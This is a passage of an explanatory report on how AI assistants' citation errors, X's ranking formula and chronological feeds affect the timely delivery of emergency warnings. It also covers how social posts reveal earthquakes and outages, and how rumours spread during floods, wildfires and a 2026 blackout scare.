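The BBC's own results suggest some progress over a similar period. In its first round, collected in December 2024, 51% of answers had significant issues, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the second round. The number of answers with no direct link fell from 25 to one. Copilot's rate of serious sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, but Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The share of answers with major accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, since the rounds had only 362 and 237 answers. The improvement is more impressive because the BBC used paid versions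 of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. However, the second round probably had fewer fast-moving stories, which could explain some of it.

The EBU and BBC don't appear to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. Newer evidence comes from other researchers, whose methods differ. Amani and colleagues found that only 1–2% of cited links were invented, though they didn't test Gemini or Copilot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a share of 3–13% for systems with search.

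Low error rates add up over an answer, as they do with factual errors. If an answer has four links and errors are independent, a 2% rate means that about 8% of answers contain at least one invented link, and a 13% rate means that about 43% do. Still, invented links are probably much rarer now than in the Tow Center's test. There is less sign of progress on claims that the cited page doesn't support.

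Republished articles also remain a problem. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* describes a test by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, which asked assistants for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Mistral's assistant found the outlets' articles republished on other sites. Because the testers asked for the outlets by name, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

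The companies have said little about specific errors. The Tow Center contacted every company whose tools it had tested, but only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed its findings. OpenAI said it helped users find good material through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution" and had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Microsoft said it respected publishers' robots.txt instructions. DW's article on the October study quotes a similar OpenAI statement, but that statement dates from February and concerned the BBC's first round. OpenAI and Anthropic replied more directly to Reporters Without Borders. OpenAI said it was examining the findings, and Anthropic said it was reviewing its search feature to find and correct cases where users saw less credible sources.

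### Why a citation raises trust

An assistant can add links to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one, so its links are a weaker sign of care than citations in most writing, where an author who cites a source risks a reader checking it. The Stanford audit found little relation between how often models cited sources and how accurate they were. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, and 97% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones carry a link, seeing a link should raise a reader's confidence only from 80% to about 81%.

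People give links in AI answers too much credit. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report a randomised experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews with or without reference links. Links increased trust and willingness to share the answer, and invalid or invented links had as large an effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree.

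The questions covered public issues such as inflation and gun control, and the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine. It wasn't significant for the question on how often adults need vaccines, which is perhaps the closest to practical safety advice. Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so links encourage some checking, at least among people who aren't in a hurry or in danger.

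In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations. Checking may have exposed the random ones, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it.

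Most people probably don't often check the sources behind an answer. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 4% of people across 27 markets always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The 4% includes people who don't use chatbots, so the share among users must be higher. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

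Checking properly also takes time. Some journalists in the EBU study needed several hours for a single answer. The woman on Quarry Road has an easier task, since she needs only the street list, the time and the name of the authority, but a dead link or an old copy could still take up minutes she needs to get out.

A wrong citation can also harm the source. In separate BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. If the same is true of public authorities, a resident who thinks the sheriff wrongly called her road safe may hesitate to follow the next evacuation order.

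## How a ranked feed orders posts and what that does to a timely warning

A ranked feed usually shows a neighbour's warning in the neighbour's own words, so misattribution is less of a problem than with assistants. Delay is the bigger risk, because ranking software orders posts mainly by how people are likely to react to them. It may show a warning hours after the danger has passed, or never show it at all.

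X is the easiest platform to examine because it has published much of the code behind For You, its ranked feed. The app opens to For You by default, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X first released code for it in 2023, when the site was still called Twitter. On 13 August 2026 it published a much fuller version, which includes the numbers that set how much each kind of reaction counts.

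### Gathering and filtering posts

When someone opens For You, the software gathers candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) calls Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows. Phoenix searches the whole platform for posts similar to those the person has liked, replied to or shared.

Suppose a river is rising towards a car park and a resident posts a warning. Thunder can supply the post to people who follow the resident. A driver who lives nearby but doesn't follow the resident depends on Phoenix to see it, and Phoenix may be unlikely to pick a flood post for someone who mostly reads about football. The software collects the driver's IP address, but that gives only a rough location.

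Filters then remove duplicates, posts from blocked accounts, posts past an age limit and posts the person has already seen. Someone who scrolled past the warning may therefore not find it in the feed when they return to check the details.

The software scores the posts that are left. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, describes how the software starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps the 50 with the highest scores, and shows 35. The extra 15 replace any posts removed in a final check for spam and rule-breaking. The software also keeps only one branch of each conversation. If the resident adds "the water has reached the school" as a reply to the first warning, the feed may show only the post with the higher score, which could be the older one.

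### Adding up the predicted reactions

For each post, a model predicts how likely this particular person is to react in each of about sixty ways. The software multiplies each probability (*p*) by a fixed number called a weight (*w*) and adds up the results:

*W* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights in the August release, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds the weight for viewing time.

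| Predicted reaction | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending it in a private message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Each second spent viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
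| Reporting the post | −234 |

After the release, some people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will react, not the number of reactions the post already has. Reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would barely affect the score.

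These are all things a person does in the app, and a useful warning may prompt few of them. A driver who reads the flood warning for ten seconds and runs to move the car has contributed only viewing time. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to the score, the same as an 8% chance of a like. A post that starts an argument can score far higher, since a 15% chance of a reply adds 0.75.

The high weight for copying a link may help warnings, because people often share them in family or street group chats. This is speculative, since the model has to predict the sharing before it happens.

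Replies counted for more in 2023 than they do now. NYU's CSMaP, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, interpreted an early file as making a reply worth 27 reposts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a revised weight of 13.5, with likes at 0.5 and reposts at 1, as they are now. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, gives a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author answered. A reply has therefore gone from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. The effect on what people see may be larger or smaller than that, because X has also replaced the model that makes the predictions.

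### Adjustments after the sum

X then adjusts the scores in several ways that affect residents' warnings. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows, so a warning loses a quarter of its score when a friend reposts it.

A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75% and a fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. This stops one busy account from filling the feed. It also penalizes a water company that posts a new update every half hour, even though each update may replace the one before.

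Other adjustments can help neighbours. If two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. A separate boost for little-known authors can lift one post towards 15th or 16th place in the feed. The author must have fewer than 1,000 followers, and the post must have fewer than 1,000 views and be no more than 24 hours old, according to Antipov.

Most people on a street would meet those conditions, but the average X user sees only 20–30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today. Many people would have to scroll through half a day's usual posts to reach a warning in 15th place. The warning would also compete with posts by every other little-known author for a single boosted place.

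Refreshing the feed doesn't always fetch new posts. X can reuse a set of scored posts for 180 seconds, so someone who refreshes every minute to follow a flood may see no new posts for up to three minutes. This delay is short compared with the others, but three minutes is still 15% of a 20-minute warning.

### What the published code can't settle

The code shows the rules for combining predictions, but the predictions come from a model trained on people's past behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued after the 2023 release that this data matters much more than the code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thinks the code built around the newer model is less transparent than it first appears.

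Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Researchers can therefore test how the published system treats a sample warning, but as several Slashdot readers objected, this doesn't prove that X runs the same system for its users. Kumari reports that X plans to update the published code as its algorithm changes, so the August weights may soon be out of date.

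### How a post's age affects its score

A simple way to favour new posts is to make every score shrink steadily with time. If *t* is the age of the post and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for the score to fall by half, then

*S* = *W* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If a post's score has a half-life of one hour, it falls to half after one hour and a quarter after two. With a half-life of 24 hours, the score is still at 97% after one hour.

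X's 2026 code doesn't appear to discount posts gradually as they age. X's guide lists no such discount, but it does list a filter that removes posts older than a limit. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments made after the weighted sum, and age affects only one of them, a boost for little-known authors that has a 24-hour limit. The filter's limits are long. Antipov gives a general cutoff of 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports different limits for different sources of posts and calls a single 48-hour rule too broad a description.

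New posts still have some advantage. In the code X released in January 2026, Thunder kept posts from followed accounts for 48 hours and fetched the newest first, according to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. The model may also have learned to predict fewer reactions to older posts. But no published rule lowers a post's score for being a day old once it is in the pool, and a warning can go out of date much sooner than that.

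### A flood warning that is useful for 20 minutes

At 17:00 a resident posts that the river will reach the Bridge Street car park in about 20 minutes. At 11:00 someone else started an argument about closing the town's swimming pool, and hundreds of people have joined in. A driver who follows both accounts opens the feed at 17:05, with about 15 minutes left to move the car.

Suppose that only three reactions count, with X's weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. The probabilities of these reactions are invented for this example. For the warning, they are 4%, 2% and 1%, so its weighted sum is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.32. For the pool argument, they are 10%, 15% and 1%, so its weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.75 + 0.20 = 1.00.

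By 18:30 the car park is under water and the warning is useless. People have replied to it with photographs of floating cars and complaints about blocked drains, so the predicted chances of a reaction rise to 10%, 20% and 2%, and the sum rises to 1.45. At 18:25 another resident whom the driver follows posts that the water has reached the school. The predicted chances for that update are 8%, 4% and 2%, which gives a sum of 0.64.

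| Time | Post | Age | Weighted sum | Score with 1-hour half-life | Score with 24-hour half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17:05 | Car park warning | 5 min | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 17:05 | Pool argument | 6 h 5 min | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 18:30 | Car park warning | 1 h 30 min | 1.45 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| 18:30 | Pool argument | 7 h 30 min | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 18:30 | School update | 5 min | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

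With the one-hour half-life, the driver sees the warning above the pool argument at 17:05 and the school update above the old warning at 18:30. The 24-hour half-life reverses both orders. The pool argument comes first while there is still time to move the car. At 18:30, 70 minutes after the warning stopped being useful, the warning ranks first and the school update last.

Waiting wouldn't have brought the warning to the top, because both posts lose half their score over the same period and the ratio between the scores stays the same unless the predictions change. The pool argument is six hours older, so at the original predictions the warning ranks above it only if 0.32 × 2^(6/*h*) is greater than 1, which requires a half-life *h* of less than about 3.7 hours.

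The warning rises in the feed later, as people react to it. X's code has no bonus for collecting likes quickly, according to codepointer, but early reactions still build on each other because they can raise the post's predicted engagement and bring it more viewers. For a flood warning, many reactions may come only after the water has arrived and people have pictures to share.

If X applies no gradual discount, the order of the driver's feed at 17:05 depends only on the sums, which are 0.32 for the warning and 1.00 for the pool argument. If the driver and the resident follow each other, the higher weight on replies raises the warning's score to 0.62, which is still too low to come first. If the driver doesn't follow the resident, the score falls to 0.24. The warning could still come first by luck, since the feed might drop the pool argument if the driver had already seen it.

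A very short half-life would push down posts that are still useful. A notice to boil tap water may matter for two days, but with a one-hour half-life its score would fall to about 1/4,000 of the original after 12 hours. No single half-life suits both this notice and the car park post. The software would need an expiry time for each post, which people who write urgent posts rarely give.

### How feeds lost their time order

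Twitter's feed originally showed the newest posts first, and public services came to rely on that. In February 2016 Twitter began placing selected posts at the top of people's feeds, at first only for users who opted in. *Twitter’s Timeline Revamp Is Already Set to Hit London’s Commuters* (Meyer, 2016) reported that Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, had announced it would stop posting many minor alerts. TfL said the change had "impacted upon our ability to reliably deliver these real-time status updates".

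TfL's planned cuts included alerts about minor bus disruptions, on an account with 197,000 followers, and alerts about faulty lifts and escalators, on an account for disabled passengers with 17,900 followers. A broken lift is a minor problem for most passengers, but it can leave a wheelchair user stranded. A ranked feed may get lift alerts to the people who need them if it learns which alerts each person reacts to, but TfL expected only its most important updates to reach people in time.

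TfL soon deleted the announcement and said it would make no immediate changes. The episode is good evidence that a public service saw out-of-order alerts as a problem, but it doesn't show that passengers missed any.

In the summer of 2023, X began sorting the posts on an account's page by number of likes for people who weren't logged in, and gave them no way to put the posts in time order. The top three posts on the technology site 9to5Google's page dated from 2022, January 2023 and 2019. On Elon Musk's page, visitors first saw a joke from April 2022 about buying Coca-Cola, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk's X now sorts posts on accounts*.

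In an emergency, people without an account often need a page like this to check, for example, what the fire service has posted in the past hour. With posts sorted by likes, they could see a popular rescue photograph from years earlier and no mention of tonight's fire. An AI assistant that opened the page without logging in would presumably have got the posts in the same order.

X also has a Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen. Musk announced in November 2025 that Grok would decide the order of posts there too. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that by February 2026 many users were complaining that their Following feed no longer showed the newest posts first. Its staff found that only paying subscribers could still choose "most recent" in the phone apps, though X's website still offered the option to everyone.

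This was a small test by one site, and X may have changed the apps since. Part of the explanation came from Grok's replies, which are weak evidence about X's plans. If the finding was right, people lost the option on their phones, which most of them would be using during a power cut or an evacuation. Grok suggested making a list of the same accounts and pinning it to the home screen, but few people would think to do that before an emergency.

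### Late warnings on Facebook

Facebook also predicts reactions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists the signals its models use, such as how long a person has spent on similar posts, how many videos the person has recently skipped and how many comments a post has. Posts collect comments as they age, so the comment count may favour an old argument over a new warning. But the list doesn't show how strongly each signal affects the order, and Facebook may discount old posts much more sharply than X does.

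Scott Roberts, who runs a storm information service in Kansas, wrote in *How to get reliable weather alerts* (Roberts, 2025) that in 2016 a friend received one of his weather outlooks on Facebook three days late. He thought that was unusual then, but he has since seen delays of up to eight days in his own feed. A reader who doesn't notice the date on an old post headed "severe storms expected today" may prepare for the wrong day or learn to ignore such posts.

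Roberts also said that Facebook shows his posts to perhaps 60–100 of his thousands of followers unless he pays to promote them. These are one person's recollections, and he was encouraging readers to get forecasts directly from forecasters like him. Still, they suggest that a person can follow a warning service and not see its warnings. He recommended weather radio, local broadcasters and phone alerts for anything urgent, and Facebook only for longer-range discussion.

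### Experiments comparing ranked and chronological feeds

Researchers have compared ranked and chronological feeds mostly to learn about politics. Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues with nearly 5,000 X users. Switching on the ranked For You feed made people's political opinions more conservative, and the effect lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. For You also showed them more posts from conservatives and activists, and ranked traditional news outlets lower.

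The lower ranking of news outlets is the finding that matters most for emergencies. If For You also ranks local news lower, a newspaper's report of a road closure would appear further down the feed, even for people who follow the paper. But the experiment was about political content, and people may react very differently to news of a flood on their own street.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, partly to see whether the ranking matched users' stated preferences. The researchers had found almost no earlier evidence on this question. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a newer study that found X's algorithm treats outrage as interest and fills people's feeds accordingly. In a flood, the algorithm could favour a post blaming the council for blocked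 drains over one that lists the closed roads.

Measures of political content, outrage and user satisfaction are poor guides to whether a feed delivers warnings on time. A feed could satisfy its users on an ordinary day and still deliver a flood warning an hour late. To measure timeliness, researchers would have to record when each person first saw a warning and compare it with the time the warning stopped being useful. The average age of all posts in a feed would be much less informative, because it doesn't matter if a holiday photograph arrives two days late.

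### The case for ranking

Platforms rank posts because most people follow more accounts than they can keep up with. A chronological feed sorts posts only by time, so ten newer posts about a football match can push a flood warning down the screen as easily as an old argument can in a ranked feed.

Suppose the accounts someone follows publish 100 posts an hour, and the person looks at 25 posts on each visit. The newest 25 cover only the past 15 minutes, so a warning posted at 17:00 is out of sight by 17:15, five minutes before it stops being useful. If the flood increases the rate to 400 posts an hour, the newest 25 cover less than four minutes.

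| Posts per hour from followed accounts | Time covered by the newest 25 posts |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 100 | 15 minutes |
| 400 | 3 minutes 45 seconds |

Newest-first order therefore works well for someone who follows a few local accounts and badly for someone who follows hundreds. It works worst for notices that stay important for a long time. At 100 posts an hour, the boil-water notice would be among the newest 25 for 15 minutes of the two days it applied. The water company could repeat it, but its followers would see it many times, and posts from other people would disappear sooner.

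TfL said in the announcement it later deleted that an earlier Twitter feature, "While you were away", had made TfL's most important messages more visible by picking out posts people had missed. A ranked feed can keep a major alert near the top for hours, which a busy chronological feed can't do.

This is a good argument for ranking by importance, but X's published formula ranks by predicted reactions. The two methods sometimes give a post a similar rank, as when thousands of people share news of a large wildfire. They are much less likely to do so for a warning that a car park will flood in 20 minutes, because the few people who need to know have little time to react, and nobody else has much reason to.

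## When ranking spreads residents' warnings and rumours faster

When many people notice the same event at once, their posts can reveal it within a minute or two, even without ranking. Ranking can then spread some of those posts far beyond their authors' followers because people react to them, and it can spread rumours for the same reason.

### Earthquakes found from tweets

The best measurements of this speed date from when Twitter still showed posts in time order. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, tested whether the US Geological Survey (USGS) could detect earthquakes from tweets alone. They used tweets from August to November 2009 that contained "earthquake" or its equivalent in another language. They removed replies, retweets and tweets with links, because these probably came from people who had heard about an earthquake rather than felt it.

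Their software looked for a sudden jump in the number of tweets by calculating

*C* = *S* / (*m* × *L* + *b*)

where *S* is the average number of tweets per minute over the past minute, *L* is the average over the hour before that, and *m* and *b* set the sensitivity. The software reported an earthquake when *C* rose above 1. At the moderate setting, *m* was 4 and *b* was 10. If nobody had mentioned earthquakes in the past hour, it took more than 10 tweets per minute to trigger a detection. If people were already sending five a minute about yesterday's earthquake, it took more than 30.

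| Setting | False triggers | Confirmed earthquakes | Possible earthquakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 48 | 3 |
| Sensitive | 75 | 61 | 10 |

About 75% of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake. One of the two false triggers at the moderate setting was a California earthquake drill. The other occurred when a landing space shuttle's sonic boom led many people to tweet that it was not an earthquake, and the software counted the word without accounting for the "not". The sensitive setting detected 13 more confirmed earthquakes but added 73 false triggers. Earle and colleagues chose the settings using the same tweets they tested them on, so the results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy.

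The USGS catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes over the same period, so the tweets revealed only a tiny share, mostly ones that many people had felt. Twitter later reported that the USGS had detected the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, in 29 seconds, and that 14 tweets had triggered an alert for an aftershock in Chile.

Earthquakes suit this method unusually well because thousands of people feel the shaking at once and most use the same word for it. Location was much less reliable because few tweets included GPS coordinates. The software usually relied on the home town in the user's profile, so it would record a New Yorker's tweet from San Francisco as coming from New York.

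### Power cuts found from posts and searches

In *Virtual Power Outage Detection Using Social Sensors*, Bauman, Tuzhilin and Zaczynski applied a similar method to power cuts. They trained a model to pick out tweets by people whose power had just gone off. These tweets tended to be short and rarely contained links. The software then looked for bursts of at least three such tweets in the area served by one power company.

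The researchers compared the results with three months of records from one large US utility. The software raised almost no false alarms. The records confirmed 15 of the 16 bursts, and the sixteenth came from hotel guests whose lights had gone out on certain floors. But the software found only 109 of the utility's 298 recorded outages, or 36.5%. About half of them had no tweets in the data, and most of the others it missed had only one or two.

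The software would probably miss a fault the size of the one on Mill Lane. Suppose 100 people live in the forty houses and each has a 1% chance of posting publicly about the power cut. The chance of three or more posts is then about 8%. A fault affecting 2,000 people would produce about 20 posts and be easy to find. Bauman and colleagues didn't report how quickly their software found each outage, so the two-minute figure for earthquakes may not apply to power cuts.

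Searches can reveal outages too. APNIC's *Towards a systematic user-based approach for studying Internet outages* (2023) describes software that looks for sudden rises in Google searches about internet failures. It found 49,000 such rises in the United States in 2020 and 2021. Most of the long ones coincided with a rise in searches about power cuts and natural disasters, which suggests that physical damage had caused the failures.

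Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of faults, works on the same principle. During a series of US technology failures in November 2026, a widely shared list named 13 services. Four were based only on Downdetector reports, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*. Bank of America and U.S. Bank said their systems were running normally, and Google saw no evidence of a broad Gmail failure. Some customers may have had real problems that the companies didn't count as outages. Others may have checked their bank's app after reading about other failures, and blamed the bank for a weak phone signal.

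### How reactions carry a post beyond its author's followers

On X, early reactions can raise a post's score, so a resident with 100 followers could reach thousands of people if enough of the first viewers react.

Suppose each viewer has a chance *s* of reacting, and each reaction brings the post *v* new viewers, because the person shared it or the software then shows it to more people. Each viewer then brings an average of *k* = *s* × *v* new viewers. If *k* is below 1, a post that starts with *N* viewers eventually reaches about *N* / (1 − *k*) people. The figures below are invented and assume that 2% of viewers react.

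| New viewers per reaction | *k* | Total reached from 100 first viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 55 | 1.1 | Grows until few new people are interested |

A modest change in how widely the software shows a post can therefore greatly change its reach. The formula doesn't include whether the post is true, so truth affects reach only if it changes how people react. People who correct a rumour may help it spread, because X's published weights don't distinguish a reply that corrects a post from one that agrees with it.

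Local warnings are at a disadvantage because *k* falls as they spread. When a warning about the Bridge Street car park reaches people further away, fewer of them have a reason to react. A rumour about a national blackout concerns everyone who sees it, so its *k* can stay high.

Warnings can also go out of date while they spread. If each round of sharing takes ten minutes and *k* is 1.1, a post that starts with 100 viewers reaches about 330 people after 20 minutes and 5,100 after three hours. By then, the car park in the warning has been under water for hours, but a rumour about next week is still current.

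Forecasters see both effects. NPR's *Weather influencers are going viral. How much should we trust them?* quotes meteorologist Matthew Cappucci, who says his Facebook posts reached more than 60 million people within two months. He also thinks bright colours and outlandish claims always attract more followers than truthful information does. Gary Lackmann, an atmospheric scientist in North Carolina, says some people pick the most extreme of several computer forecasts to post. But he has also seen local weather accounts help spread official information, and he thinks there is a real need for forecasts tailored to a particular place.

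### The Mid North Coast floods

In May 2025, floods on the Mid North Coast of New South Wales, Australia, killed five people and cut power to more than 5,000 homes. Authorities issued more than 530 flood warnings for the region, 70 of them at the highest level. *Community experiences of the Mid North Coast Floods* (Marx, 2026) examined what people wrote under warnings on Facebook, Instagram and X. Marx, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, selected 18 accounts, most of them belonging to public agencies, and collected 858 warning posts and 29,679 comments from 16 to 25 May.

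NSW Incident Alerts, an unofficial Facebook page that gathers and reposts official warnings, received about 16,000 comments, or 54% of the total. One of its posts had about 2,200 comments and another had about 3,600 shares, the highest figures in the study. Warnings posted by official services could also attract a lot of attention. One Fire and Rescue NSW post had about 1,700 comments and another had about 2,100 shares.

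Much of what residents wrote was practical. One reported 290 mm of rain in Wauchope since 9 am the previous day. Another asked for the best route from Harrington to a medical appointment in Maitland. People planning long drives asked others to confirm that roads were open, because the official apps, council websites and Google Maps disagreed. One couple with two hours left to drive took a 15-hour detour.

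Residents also used the comments to work out whether a warning applied to them. Agencies often described the affected area by river or council district, and people didn't always know which district their town was in. The State Emergency Service did name specific towns, but residents struggled to find the right warning among so many posts. Pages like NSW Incident Alerts could make this harder by combining warnings from across the state.

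Some commenters also posted false information. A few blamed the floods on government weather modification. Others made honest mistakes, such as naming the wrong agency for disaster payments, which their neighbours tried to correct. The study didn't count true and false comments, so it can't show which spread further.

Marx argues that platforms reward pages that keep people reading and commenting, and show fewer people the posts that send users off the platform. Agencies often directed residents to their own apps and maps, while NSW Incident Alerts put the information in its posts. Marx warns that advertising and sponsorship can give unofficial pages a reason to exaggerate, though the study doesn't show that NSW Incident Alerts did.

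This is a plausible explanation for the 54%, but the study couldn't test it. One researcher read each comment and sorted it by theme, discussing unclear cases with a colleague, which is a good way to learn what confused people and what they asked each other. But Marx had no data on how many people saw each post or where it appeared in their feeds, and the claim that platforms penalise posts with links comes from earlier research.

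NSW Incident Alerts may have received more comments because it had more followers, posted more often or allowed livelier discussion. Marx doesn't report how many of the 858 posts came from that page. Agencies may also have received fewer comments because people followed their links and found what they needed. An agency could run a better test by publishing the same warning with and without a link and comparing how many people in the affected area saw each version in time.

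The researchers also couldn't collect comments from private groups, where neighbours may exchange the most local information, or from people who had lost both power and signal. One resident complained that even the radio was telling them to check an app.

### Anger and false claims during the Los Angeles fires

During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the posts that drew the most reactions were much angrier than the typical user's posts. In *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires*, Chen, Hagen and colleagues (2026) analysed posts on X about California's fires from 2016 to early 2025. They used three methods to calculate the share of reposts mentioning government agencies that was negative.

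| How they counted negative reposts | Share at the peak of the fires |
| --- | --- |
| Each user counts equally | 39.2% |
| Weighted by views | 49.8% |
| Weighted by likes, reposts and replies | 80.2% |

The middle row is closer to what people saw than the first or last row. Negative posts received about half of views, roughly 11 percentage points more than if every user had counted equally. Ranking may have caused some of that difference, and so may the larger followings of some angry accounts, which would have given them more views in a chronological feed too.

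These figures measure hostility to government, and a hostile post can be true. For example, a resident who complained that a hydrant had no water might have been giving neighbours useful information.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for stricter action by platforms, reported in a July 2025 study of false claims that posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones had received more views on X during the fires than those of the federal disaster agency FEMA, the Los Angeles Times and a group of other news outlets and emergency agencies combined. A campaign group has reason to choose a striking comparison, and total views depend heavily on how often an account posts and how many followers it has. The comparison is good evidence that official accounts had a small share of attention on X, but weaker evidence that ranking was the reason.

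### The blackout rumour of November 2026

In late October 2026 people began posting that the United States would soon lose power or internet access for three to 90 days. Many gave 17 November as the date. FEMA had announced in September that on that day it would test the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television broadcasts. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, reports that fact-checkers at the broadcaster France 24 traced the rumour to the test.

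Other real announcements made the blackout rumour easier to believe. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* describes the national emergency that President Donald Trump declared in August over the security of the power grid, and FORTRESS America, a Pentagon programme that aims to keep military bases supplied during disruptions. Neither involved a plan to cut off anyone's electricity.

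Then several large systems failed within a week. Microsoft had an outage from 12 to 14 November, and on 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide. Faults at banks, Apple and the National Security Agency followed. Officials and companies blamed separate technical problems, but people who had already seen the rumour could take each failure as confirmation of it.

Newsroom America's *PolitiFact debunks Nov. 17 blackout claims, reports rise in infant bleeding* (2026) describes a Spanish-language TikTok post that claimed the blackout had already begun and cited the Microsoft and flight disruptions as proof. Another TikTok account altered a video of Trump so that he appeared to announce a 90-day blackout, and used it to encourage people to buy cryptocurrency. On X, an account called Whale News Daily warned that bank balances would fall to zero and gave similar advice.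 Wilkins found that a Facebook video about a coming attack on technology received more than 57,000 likes.

FEMA did not deny the rumour until 16 November, the day before the test, when it said there was "no secret emergency" and no blackout, according to James (2026), in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today’s Emergency Alert Test*. By then the rumour had been spreading for about three weeks. Grok also correctly said that no blackout was planned, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026).

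A lack of explanations probably helped the rumours spread. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports on six outages analysed by PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media. On the second day of the Microsoft outage, speculative posts nearly tripled, and almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. More than half the posts about the outage at Chase, a large bank, linked it to other failures. Some of this speculation was reasonable, because Downdetector recorded more outages that week than in any other week of the past year, and some of the companies said they had caused their own faults while fixing security flaws.

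PeakMetrics suspected that automated accounts (bots) wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories, so people apparently wrote most of these false claims. A company spokesperson said that most of the bot activity was meant to manipulate the platforms' algorithms. But during an outage at the software company Workday, suspected bots were only slightly more common among conspiracy posts (34%) than among other posts (27%). The figures count posts, not views, so they can't show whether the bots got the rumours ranked higher.

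They also don't show how many people believed the rumours. In Watford's *Outages, alerts new fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, says that viral posts aren't evidence of a wider change in beliefs and that most such theories soon fade.

### How a shortage rumour can come true

Unlike a rumour about a power cut, a rumour about a shortage can make itself true. When people see a post that petrol is running out, some fill up early. The extra demand creates queues and closes a few pumps. Others then post genuine photographs of the closed pumps, and more drivers go to fill up.

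Suppose a town has 10,000 cars, and each is filled with 40 litres of petrol every ten days. Drivers buy 40,000 litres a day, tankers deliver the same amount, and the petrol stations hold another 80,000 litres. On a typical day, the average car has room for about 20 more litres.

| | Normal day | First day of the rumour | Second day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers who want to fill up | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 others |
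| Litres they want | 40,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Litres available, including delivery | 120,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Litres left at the end of the day | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The stations run dry on the second day, although deliveries haven't fallen and nobody has driven further than usual. The petrol has moved from the stations' tanks into people's cars. The rumour was false when someone posted it but came true about a day later, so by then a fact-check from the first morning would falsely reassure people.

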